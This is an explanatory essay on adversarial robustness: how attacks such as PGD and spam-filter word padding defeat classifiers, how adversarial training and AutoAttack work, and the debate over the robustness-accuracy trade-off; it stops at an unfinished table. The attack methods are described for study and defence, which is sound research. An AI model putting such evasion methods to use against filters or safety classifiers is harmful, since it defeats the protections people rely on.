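# The costs of training AI systems to almost never fail on adversarial inputs

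## What failure under attack means and what it can cost to prevent

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a trained system fail. Systems that do well on ordinary data often do very badly on such inputs, and a large research field has developed over the past decade or so to find them and defend against them. The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs while a model is learning and train the model on them. This lowers the failure rate under attack, but it can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, require more data and computing power, and lead the model to give fewer useful answers. Researchers disagree about whether these drawbacks are inherent to the problem or come only from current methods.

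*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports an attack that reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 95.01% to 0.00% on test photographs it had not seen in training. The classifier was a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attack had full access to the network and could shift every pixel in the test photographs by at most 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice.

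Text filters have the same weakness, and attackers found it earlier. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at the MIT Spam Conference that one spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another. Suppose a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks any message that scores above 5. A spam message with the words "lottery" (4) and "refund" (3) scores 7. If the spammer adds three harmless words that each have a weight of −1, the score drops to 4 and the message gets through. Lowering the threshold to 3 would block this message and reduce the miss rate (the share of harmful items that a filter lets through), but only until the spammer adds a fourth harmless word. It would also block an honest message about a school lottery that scores 4, which raises the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that a filter rejects).

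### Standard error and robust error

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the usual goal of training as a low expected loss on ordinary inputs. This is the standard error:

standard error = E [ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, a measure of how bad the model's answer is, and E is the average over the inputs that the system meets in ordinary use. The robust error puts an attacker inside the average:

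robust error = E [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Δ is the perturbation set, which contains the changes the attacker may make, and δ is one such change. The formula takes the most damaging change for each input, then averages over inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the standard error is the share of wrong answers without an attack, and the robust error is the share with one. Standard accuracy is then one minus the standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The allowed changes include leaving the input alone, so the robust error is never smaller than the standard error.

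*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), describes robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error covers inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error covers inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the dividing line between two classes for an allowed change to push them over. The network in the CIFAR-10 example had a natural error of 4.99% and a boundary error of 95.01%. Shafahi and colleagues also tested a comparable network after adversarial training. It got 87.25% of ordinary photographs right and 45.84% of attacked ones, so its natural error was 12.75% and its boundary error was 41.41%. Adversarial training had removed more than 53 points of boundary error and added almost 8 points of natural error. Researchers call this kind of exchange a robustness-accuracy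 trade-off.

Each of these figures is meaningful only with its perturbation set, Δ. For images, Δ usually contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a limit ε. Another common set limits the overall size of the change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Researchers have also studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions, and Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set depends on the application. The set must not be too large, because the formula assumes that y remains the correct label after the change. An attacker who may alter each pixel by more than half of the brightness range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and no classifier could label that correctly.

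### One round of adversarial training

The same paper by Mądry and colleagues supplied the training method that most later work builds on. It aims to make the robust error small by solving two problems in alternation: find the worst allowed change for each training input, then adjust the parameters so that the model does better on the changed inputs. For the search it uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a procedure that moves by small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever it strays outside. (As an attack, PGD climbs the loss rather than descending it; the name comes from the general method.)

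A round begins with a batch of labelled training images, each moved to a random starting point within the allowed set. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the harmful direction and projects the result back into the allowed set:

new x = Π ( x + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y; θ) ) )

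The symbol ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps. Take a pixel with an original brightness of 100, which may therefore range from 92 to 108, and suppose that it starts at 103 and that more brightness keeps hurting the model. It goes to 105, then to 107. The next step would carry it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. All the pixels move in this way at once. (In practice the loss here is a smooth one, cross-entropy, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class. A loss of 0 or 1 has no useful slope to climb.)

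After the attack's last step, the training program feeds the altered images to the network with their original labels and changes θ to lower the loss on them. Under certain conditions, a parameter update computed at the worst-case input also reduces the worst-case loss, a result from optimisation theory known as Danskin's theorem. Neural networks do not meet those conditions exactly, and the attack finds only approximate worst cases, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. Each update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start from scratch on the next batch.

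Repeating the attack step accounts for the extra computation. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels. An ordinary training iteration needs only one pass of each kind. Shafahi and colleagues calculate that K attack steps make the work roughly K + 1 times as large, so ten steps bring the total to 11 forward and 11 backward passes.

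Training time usually grows by less than the factor of K + 1 that the count of passes predicts. In the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven attack steps took 5,418, about seven times as long. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for one ordinary pass through the training data and 123.85 seconds with twenty attack steps, about 6.4 times as long rather than 21. For a detector of faked audio, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) estimates that ten steps add 220% to training time. K + 1 looks more like an upper limit than an estimate, but training a large model for three to seven times as long is still a serious expense.

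Some of the extra training time is avoidable. Shafahi and colleagues used each backward pass both to update the parameters and to improve the attack, and trained on each batch several times in a row. Their network reached 46.82% robust accuracy after 785 minutes, practically the time of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that one attack step from a random starting point could be enough, with a CIFAR-10 classifier reaching 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. It also named the danger, "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to withstand only the one-step attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), which still counts adversarial training among the leading defences, gives a severe example from a set of medical images. After plain one-step training, a network correctly classified about 81% of images under the one-step attack but only about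 2% under a ten-step attack.

### How researchers measure robust error

A developer who had run only the one-step test would have reported that medical network as a success. The same problem can arise with any large network, because nobody can compute the maximum in the robust error exactly. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss changes that would fool the network, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 86.0% of images correctly when the attack computed its changes on an ordinarily trained copy of the network. Its accuracy was 56.1% when the attack targeted the network itself with one step, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

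Two tools have made such figures easier to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for the model under test. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than published for nearly all of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with the allowed perturbations fixed for each dataset. The ranking also records any lower accuracy found with other attacks, including adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence.

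Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the strongest possible attack. A good score on it is evidence of robustness to one group of attacks within one perturbation set.

### Three goals under one name

People often conflate goals that differ greatly in difficulty when they talk about systems that "almost never fail". A developer may want few failures on ordinary inputs. This goal is close on CIFAR-10, where *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best ordinary accuracy of 99.5%, or one error in 200 photographs.

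A developer may instead want few failures anywhere within a small perturbation set. For the same photographs and a limit of 8 brightness levels, the most robust of the 98 models that Bunzel compared classifies 93.6% correctly without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its failure rate under attack, about one in four, is still well above zero after years of work on a problem with tiny images, ten classes and an attacker bound by strict rules. The goal is at least well defined, and progress towards it is measurable.

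The most demanding goal is to fail rarely on any input that an attacker can write. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within ε. The spammer in the earlier example may add fifty words, misspell the words that give the message away or rewrite it from the beginning. Only the message's purpose has to stay the same, and no distance between two strings of text captures that. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and for text even a small change is hard to define, since adding one "not" can reverse the correct label while adding a page of padding leaves it unchanged. There is no agreed set of inputs over which to take the maximum. There is no natural average either, because an attacker who finds one input that works can send it a thousand times. A filter can therefore have a tiny failure rate on a test set and still fail whenever a determined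 person wants it to. This goal comes closest to high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in use and which Redwood Research has studied with a text filter.

### The kinds of cost and four views of them

The drawback of robust training that researchers discuss most is lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel calculates that robust image classifiers are on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, depending on the task. Tsipras and colleagues point out that robust training may also need more examples and more computing time. It can need a larger model too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

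For filters and language models, the drawback is often false alarms. A language model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. Developers will miss this if they look only at the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce the failure sought). Finally, training against attacks changes both how a model represents its input internally and how it behaves. This change isn't necessarily harmful. For example, Tsipras and colleagues found that robust image classifiers rely on features that look more meaningful to people.

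There are four competing views on where these costs come from and what to do about them. The first, which Tsipras and colleagues defend, is that the trade-off comes from the data. An attacker can reverse some of the patterns that help a model on ordinary inputs, so the model must give up either those patterns or robustness. The second is that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for most real tasks, but limited data and imperfect training methods keep developers from finding it. The third is that zero failures is the wrong target, because removing the last failures can cost more than tolerating them. The fourth is that a system can come close to zero failures at an acceptable cost if it may reject more inputs, as long as wrongly rejecting an input does little harm.

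## The view that the trade-off lies in the data

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust training would reduce accuracy even with unlimited data and a perfect training method. They support this with an invented classification task simple enough for exact proofs.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each item belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and has d + 1 numerical features. One feature, the strong one, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Because η is small, each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the class.

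Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, while a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. For an item of class +1, the average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

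Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. For an item of class +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The same classifier is now right about 0.1% of the time, even though each change is tiny compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

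The result depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average would still be right 97.7% of the time and would beat the strong feature. At 0.03, it would be no better than chance.

### Why no classifier can avoid the trade-off

A more sophisticated classifier could combine the strong and weak features in some clever way. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this doesn't help. If a classifier of any kind has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker may change each feature by at least 2η, then

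robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

(Here δ is a share of errors, not a change to an input as in the formula for robust error.)

The proof works because a shift of 2η turns a mean of η into −η. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 item have exactly the same distribution as those of an ordinary −1 item, so the classifier cannot use them to detect the attack.

In 100 typical items with p = 0.95, the strong feature indicates the correct class for 95 and the wrong class for 5. An item is a conflict if its strong feature indicates one class and its weak features come from the distribution of the other. Without an attack, the weak features always come from the correct distribution, so the only conflicts are the 5 items with a wrong strong feature. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can make only one mistake, so it can follow the strong feature in at most one of these 5 conflicts, or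 20%. Under attack, the weak features always come from the wrong distribution, so the 95 items with a correct strong feature all become conflicts. The classifier can't tell them from ordinary conflicts, so it again follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them, which gives at most 19 right answers.

In the other 5 attacked items, every feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier could get these right only by sometimes answering against all of its evidence, and the algebra shows why that doesn't pay. Let v be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong feature, and u the share of all other items in which it answers against both kinds of feature. Then

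standard error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

robust accuracy = (1 − p)·u + p·v

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives p²u/(1 − p) + p·v. This is at least as large as the robust accuracy whenever p is at least one half, which proves the theorem.

For p = 0.95, a standard accuracy of 99.9% allows at most 1.9% robust accuracy, 99% allows 19%, 96% allows 76%, and 95% allows 95%. Lowering standard accuracy further can't raise robust accuracy above 95%, because a classifier can't do better under attack than without one. So on this task, no amount of money can bring the failure rate under attack below 5%. A developer who wants a system that almost never fails would have to find better features or restrict the attacker.

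The loss of standard accuracy depends on how well a classifier can do with the features that an attacker can't reverse, so the theorem doesn't imply that robustness always requires a large loss. Switching from the average to the strong feature lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by almost 95 points. If the strong feature were right 99% of the time, the same switch would lower standard accuracy by less than one point.

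### What more data does and does not change

Because the theorem assumes full knowledge of the distribution, extra training data can't remove the trade-off on this task. The training method still matters, though. Tsipras and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Under slightly stricter conditions (η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975), they prove that ordinary training gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives a classifier that ignores the weak features and has a standard and robust accuracy of p. A unit of weight on a weak feature raises the score of the correct class by η on average, but the attacker can lower that score by ε, so when ε is larger than η, the weight lowers the score on average under attack.

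Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasing numbers of examples to see whether real data behave in a similar way. They were testing a common belief that adversarial training works like data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images, and should therefore improve standard accuracy. Adversarial training did improve standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although the early benefit was smaller.

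With all the training images, the loss in standard accuracy usually grew with the attacker's limit. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% with adversarial training at a limit of 2 brightness levels, 86.54% at 4 and 79.57% at 8. Mixing ordinary and attacked images in equal parts, at a limit of 8, raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. On MNIST, training against changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range did not reduce standard accuracy, which was 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training.

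These results count against a simple version of the data-shortage explanation, in which the loss should shrink steadily as data are added. The loss could still shrink again with far more images than these collections contain. Only a proof can cover unlimited data, and a proof needs assumptions about where the data come from.

### A theorem for models that learn from examples in their input

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a similar loss occurs in a much broader family of tasks than the invented one. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and linear transformers are a simplified version that is easier to analyse. The network receives labelled examples of a new two-class task, followed by one unlabelled item, and classifies that item without any change to its parameters,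 which is known as in-context learning.

In Kumano's tasks, each item is its label y times a draw from a normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes the noise. Tasks differ by a random rotation. The attacker can move the unlabelled item by a limited total distance but can't alter the labelled examples. Even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples in each, a network that minimises the loss under attack has an error on unattacked items that is a fixed amount above the lowest possible.

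The theorem requires several conditions:

- The mean μ is not zero, and there is some noise in every direction.
- The attacker's limit is above zero but smaller than the length of μ, so the attacker can't cancel the whole difference between the classes.
- Training finds the true minimum of a suitable smooth loss, such as the logistic loss.
- The directions that carry information about the class have at least two different noise levels. Kumano writes r for the number of these levels, and the network needs at least r layers.

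If r = 1, adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy. The formula for the best classifier when the features are independent shows why. On ordinary inputs, feature i should have the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is its variance. Under attack, the best weight is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's limit. When all the variances are equal, adding τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the classifier's answers stay the same. When the variances differ, the features with little noise lose the largest share of their weight.

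For example, one feature might have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The best ordinary classifier weights them 1 and 30, because the second is so reliable. Kumano's formulas give it a standard accuracy of 99.9%, but a robust accuracy of only 0.9% against an attacker who can move an item by a total distance of 0.58. The best robust classifier weights the features 0.5 and about 0.3, and has a standard accuracy of 88.0% and a robust accuracy of 69.2%.

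This weighting is the best under attack among all possible classifiers, so the loss does not come from the network's simplicity. Unequal noise is also a much weaker requirement than one strong feature among thousands of weak ones. However, the fixed loss can be very small, and the proof covers only normally distributed data with a mean and covariance that all tasks share. The result is very recent, and Kumano reports that generative AI tools supplied critical ingredients of the proofs, which he then checked himself.

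Kumano also trained standard, non-linear transformers on real photographs. On the Tiny ImageNet dataset, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These experiments used limited data, so they can't show whether the data or the training caused the drop in standard accuracy.

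### Whether real images have this structure

Tsipras and colleagues looked for weak features in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels barely related to the correct answer. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain strength of correlation, as the theory predicts. On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. (The published test figures for the robust classifier can't both be right, since they show higher accuracy under attack than without one.) Ordinary training on only the most informative pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness.

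This fits the theory, but only for a linear classifier and two digits. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that some of the weak correlations may be accidents of a limited sample. More examples would stop a classifier from relying on accidental patterns.

Nobody can check the premise directly for photographs, because nobody knows the distribution they come from. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues that every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but that the limits for real image collections cannot be known exactly. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Dohmatob derives limits of this kind from the geometry of the classes alone.

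Researchers can calculate how much the data limit robustness when the images are artificial, because they know how a program generates them. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) does this for a generator that imitates CIFAR-10. For a quarter of the images, a change no larger than a tenth of the image's overall size must be enough to fool any classifier. Adversarially trained networks failed at changes about ten times smaller, so the calculated limit does not explain why those networks were not more robust.

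A mathematical result gives a more direct reason for doubt. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) compares the best robust classifier with the best ordinary one on two-class tasks where the data vary smoothly and the developer may choose any classifier. If the ordinary classifier's boundary between the classes is smooth, the robust boundary lies within a distance of it proportional to ε, the attacker's limit. If the ordinary boundary may have corners, the distance is proportional to √ε. In both cases, the gap between the two classifiers shrinks towards zero as ε does.

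Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem holds for every classifier. The two results are compatible for other reasons. The strong feature in the invented task takes only two values, so the data don't vary smoothly. More importantly, a small shift of the boundary can change many answers if many items lie close to it. In the example with 10,000 weak features, changing each of them by about 0.03 is enough to carry a typical item across the boundary of the averaging classifier. Morris and colleagues' result guarantees a small loss of accuracy for a sufficiently small attack, but doesn't establish whether 8 brightness levels is small enough for photographs. That depends largely on how far apart the classes lie in real image collections, which supporters of the data-shortage view have measured.

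Even where a trade-off exists, some of the loss in standard accuracy may be avoidable. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples of tasks where several classifiers are equally accurate under attack but differ in standard accuracy. A training method that reliably found the one with the highest standard accuracy would lose less.

### Whether people are accurate and robust classifiers

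The most intuitive objection to the view of Tsipras and colleagues is that people recognise a cat in a photograph even after someone has shifted the pixels by 8 brightness levels. If people are both accurate and robust, then a classifier with both properties exists, so the data can't rule one out.

Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than machine learning models on some benchmarks. The models may do better there because they use fragile patterns that people don't respond to. On this account, human vision resembles the classifier that uses only the strong feature. That classifier is hard to fool but can't reach the highest standard accuracy.

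Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Their best network had a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming people would recognise every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy under attack was 90.46%. That assumption is generous, and because the attack targeted the network, people might do worse against one designed to fool them.

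The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their original class clearly, and some clearly showed a different one. After they removed these images, the estimate for people rose to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. With or without the unclear images, people were about 17 points ahead. Three raters from one team are a small sample, but a gap of that size suggests that attacked photographs still contain a lot of usable information that the network missed. In the invented task, the attack leaves no further information for a better classifier to use. The study doesn't show that people could match the 99.5% standard accuracy of the best ordinary networks, so it doesn't refute the first answer of Tsipras and colleagues.

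*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) goes further and argues that people are not robust either. Its mathematical limits apply to any system that sorts images into classes, including a person viewing them on a monitor. Its example is a small overlay that makes a parachute appear in a picture. But adding a parachute may change the correct label, in which case a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake. The example is therefore weak evidence about changes that leave the correct label the same.

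Even if human vision proves that a better classifier is possible, robust training may not find it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people chose between two categories for each of 1,008 artificial images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed. The four classifiers predicted an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted it at least 85% of the time. If the two categories were the two classifiers' answers, as the design suggests, the average had to be near 50%, because every choice agreed with exactly one classifier. The result is still informative because none of the four matched human judgement noticeably better than the rest.

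Tsipras and colleagues also answer the objection by arguing that, even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, today's models may get their accuracy from fragile patterns. Robust training would then lower accuracy by removing those patterns. This plausibly explains why accuracy falls in practice, but relying on it means giving up the claim that the data make the loss unavoidable.

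## The view that the trade-off comes from limited data and training methods

People who attribute the trade-off to limited data and imperfect training first have to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They point to human vision, and they have measured how far apart the classes are in real image datasets.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call labelled data r-separated if any two items from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). They looked for the closest pair of images with different labels, first within the training set and then between the test and training sets.

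| Dataset | Closest pair, both from training | Closest pair, one from test and one from training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel, while the usual attacker may change each pixel by at most 8. Yang and colleagues excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

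Separated classes always allow a perfectly robust classifier. Let the classifier measure the distance from its input to the nearest item of each class and answer with the closest class. Suppose an attacker takes an item x of class y and moves it by less than r, to x′. Then

distance from x′ to class y < r

distance from x′ to any other class > 2r − r = r

The first line holds because x itself belongs to class y. The second line holds because an item of another class within r of x′ would be less than 2r from x, which the separation rules out. The closest class is therefore still y. In CIFAR-10, an attacked training image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class.

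Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task are not separated. Items of different classes can be arbitrarily close because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features have no upper or lower limit.

The proof needs the distance to the complete classes, but the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that any closer pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. However, a sample can look well separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose someone draws 60,000 items from the invented task with 10,000 weak features. Almost certainly, every pair from different classes will differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs changes of only 0.06. Relative to the attack, this sample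 is much better separated than CIFAR-10. Yet Tsipras and colleagues' theorem limits a classifier with 99% standard accuracy to 19% robust accuracy. With thousands of features, large distances between individual items are normal, and they are little evidence of whether an attacker can make one class look like another.

### From existence to learning

Even when the classes are separated, a developer has to find the robust classifier from examples. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a task in which this is practically impossible. Each item has large features that are +1 or −1 at random, and a table with no pattern assigns a class to every combination of them. One more feature indicates the class directly, but it is so small that an attacker can set it to zero.

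A classifier that uses only the small feature is always right when there is no attack. Perfect robustness is also possible, because a classifier that stores the whole table is always right even under attack. But suppose there are 22 large features and 50,000 training examples. The table then has about 4.2 million entries, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. For the other entries, no learning method can do better than chance once the attacker has erased the small feature. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6% on average over all possible tables.

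Photographs have patterns that a random table lacks, so this result doesn't estimate how much data image classifiers need. It does show that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if one exists and an accurate one is easy to learn. Prach and Lampert also prove that a robust classifier can always be learned from enough data if one exists, but their guarantee requires absurd amounts. If a classifier can withstand changes of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples are enough to learn one that withstands changes half as large 99% of the time.

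The amount of data needed also depends on how far apart the classes are. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study tasks that some linear classifier solves perfectly under attack. If the classes are only just far enough apart, then on some of these tasks every learning method has a robust error of order d/n after n examples, where d is the number of features. The standard error can fall as 1/n on the same tasks, so robustness may take thousands of times more data when there are thousands of features. If the classes are clearly further apart than the attack requires, the robust error also falls as 1/n, whatever d is. This result requires a flat boundary between the classes, so it doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, even though image collections have wide gaps between classes.

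Experiments support the claim that networks have trouble learning robustness from limited data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that an adversarially trained network classified 100% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, even under attack. On test images it got 87.3% right without an attack and 45.8% with one. The network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, but much of the robustness it learned did not carry over to new ones. The difference between training and test accuracy is called the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found a gap in standard accuracy of about 6 percentage points after ordinary training and 16 after adversarial training. The gap in robust accuracy was 50 points.

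They also showed that adding dropout to training can narrow these gaps. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which discourages it from memorising examples. Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any change in the network's answer under attack. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered robust accuracy when combined with plain adversarial training. Still, an old technique improved both kinds of accuracy at once, so at least some of the earlier loss must have come from the training method.

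### How correct extra data can do harm

It is puzzling that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, because the attacked images have correct labels and should give the network more information. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a small regression problem to show how correct information can make a model worse.

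The model predicts a number by multiplying each of three features by its own weight and adding the results. There are too few examples to determine the weights, so many settings fit the data perfectly, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In large neural networks, many settings of the parameters also fit the training data, and the training method determines which one the network ends up with.

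Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. This fixes the third weight at 1 but gives no information about the other two, so the method sets them to 0. If the first two features vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 9, the expected squared error is

standard error = 1 · (w₁ − 1)² + 9 · (w₂ − 0)²

For the estimate (0, 0), this is 1.

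Now suppose an attacker can add (1, 1, −1) to any input or subtract it. This never changes the correct value, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Adversarial training therefore adds the altered example (1, 1, 0), again with the value 1. Fitting this example requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are (0.5, 0.5). The standard error is now 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

The extra example reduced the error in the first weight, but the method divided the adjustment equally between the two weights, which created an error in the second, where mistakes count nine times as much. Raghunathan and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an extra example increases the standard error. With true weights of 1 and 0 in the unseen directions, this happens whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. If the variances were equal, the same example would halve the error. One more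 example in a different direction, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine both weights exactly and eliminate the error.

The 2019 paper illustrates a version of this problem in which the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Almost all inputs are already whole numbers, so a straight line fits them nearly perfectly. Robust training must also fit the flat stretch around each whole number, so it produces a staircase. With 40 examples, the staircase had the wrong height wherever data were missing, but with 25,000 it was more accurate than the result of ordinary training.

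### Whether more images close the gap

If CIFAR-10 behaves like these examples, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink with more training images. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that the difference in standard error between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks narrowed as they added images. They take this as a sign that the difference would disappear with unlimited data.

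That conclusion extrapolates well beyond the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. It also conflicts with the experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training helped when there were few training images and hurt when there were many. For MNIST, the 2019 paper attributes the disagreement to the starting values of the network's parameters. With different starting values, adversarial training gave a lower test error than ordinary training, and the two errors converged as the training set grew. Neither paper explains the disagreement on CIFAR-10.

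Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues suggesting that both patterns could be parts of the same curve. When the attack is weak, the gap widens and then narrows as data are added, but when the attack is strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues confirmed this only in simulations, so it is a possible but unproven explanation for the CIFAR-10 results.

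### Robust self-training

Extra data are most useful if they don't need labels, because labelling is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proposed robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and several other groups developed similar ideas at about the same time. The developer first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images. This network is accurate but fragile, which doesn't matter because it is only used to label a large set of unattacked images. The developer then trains a new network adversarially on both sets of images.

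In the regression example, unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies much more than the first. Robust self-training keeps w₁ + w₂ = 1, so that the attack has no effect. Among the weights that satisfy this, it chooses those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. This means minimising 1 · w₁² + 9 · w₂², which gives (0.9, 0.1). If the inputs are normally distributed, the three methods compare as follows:

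| Training | First two weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
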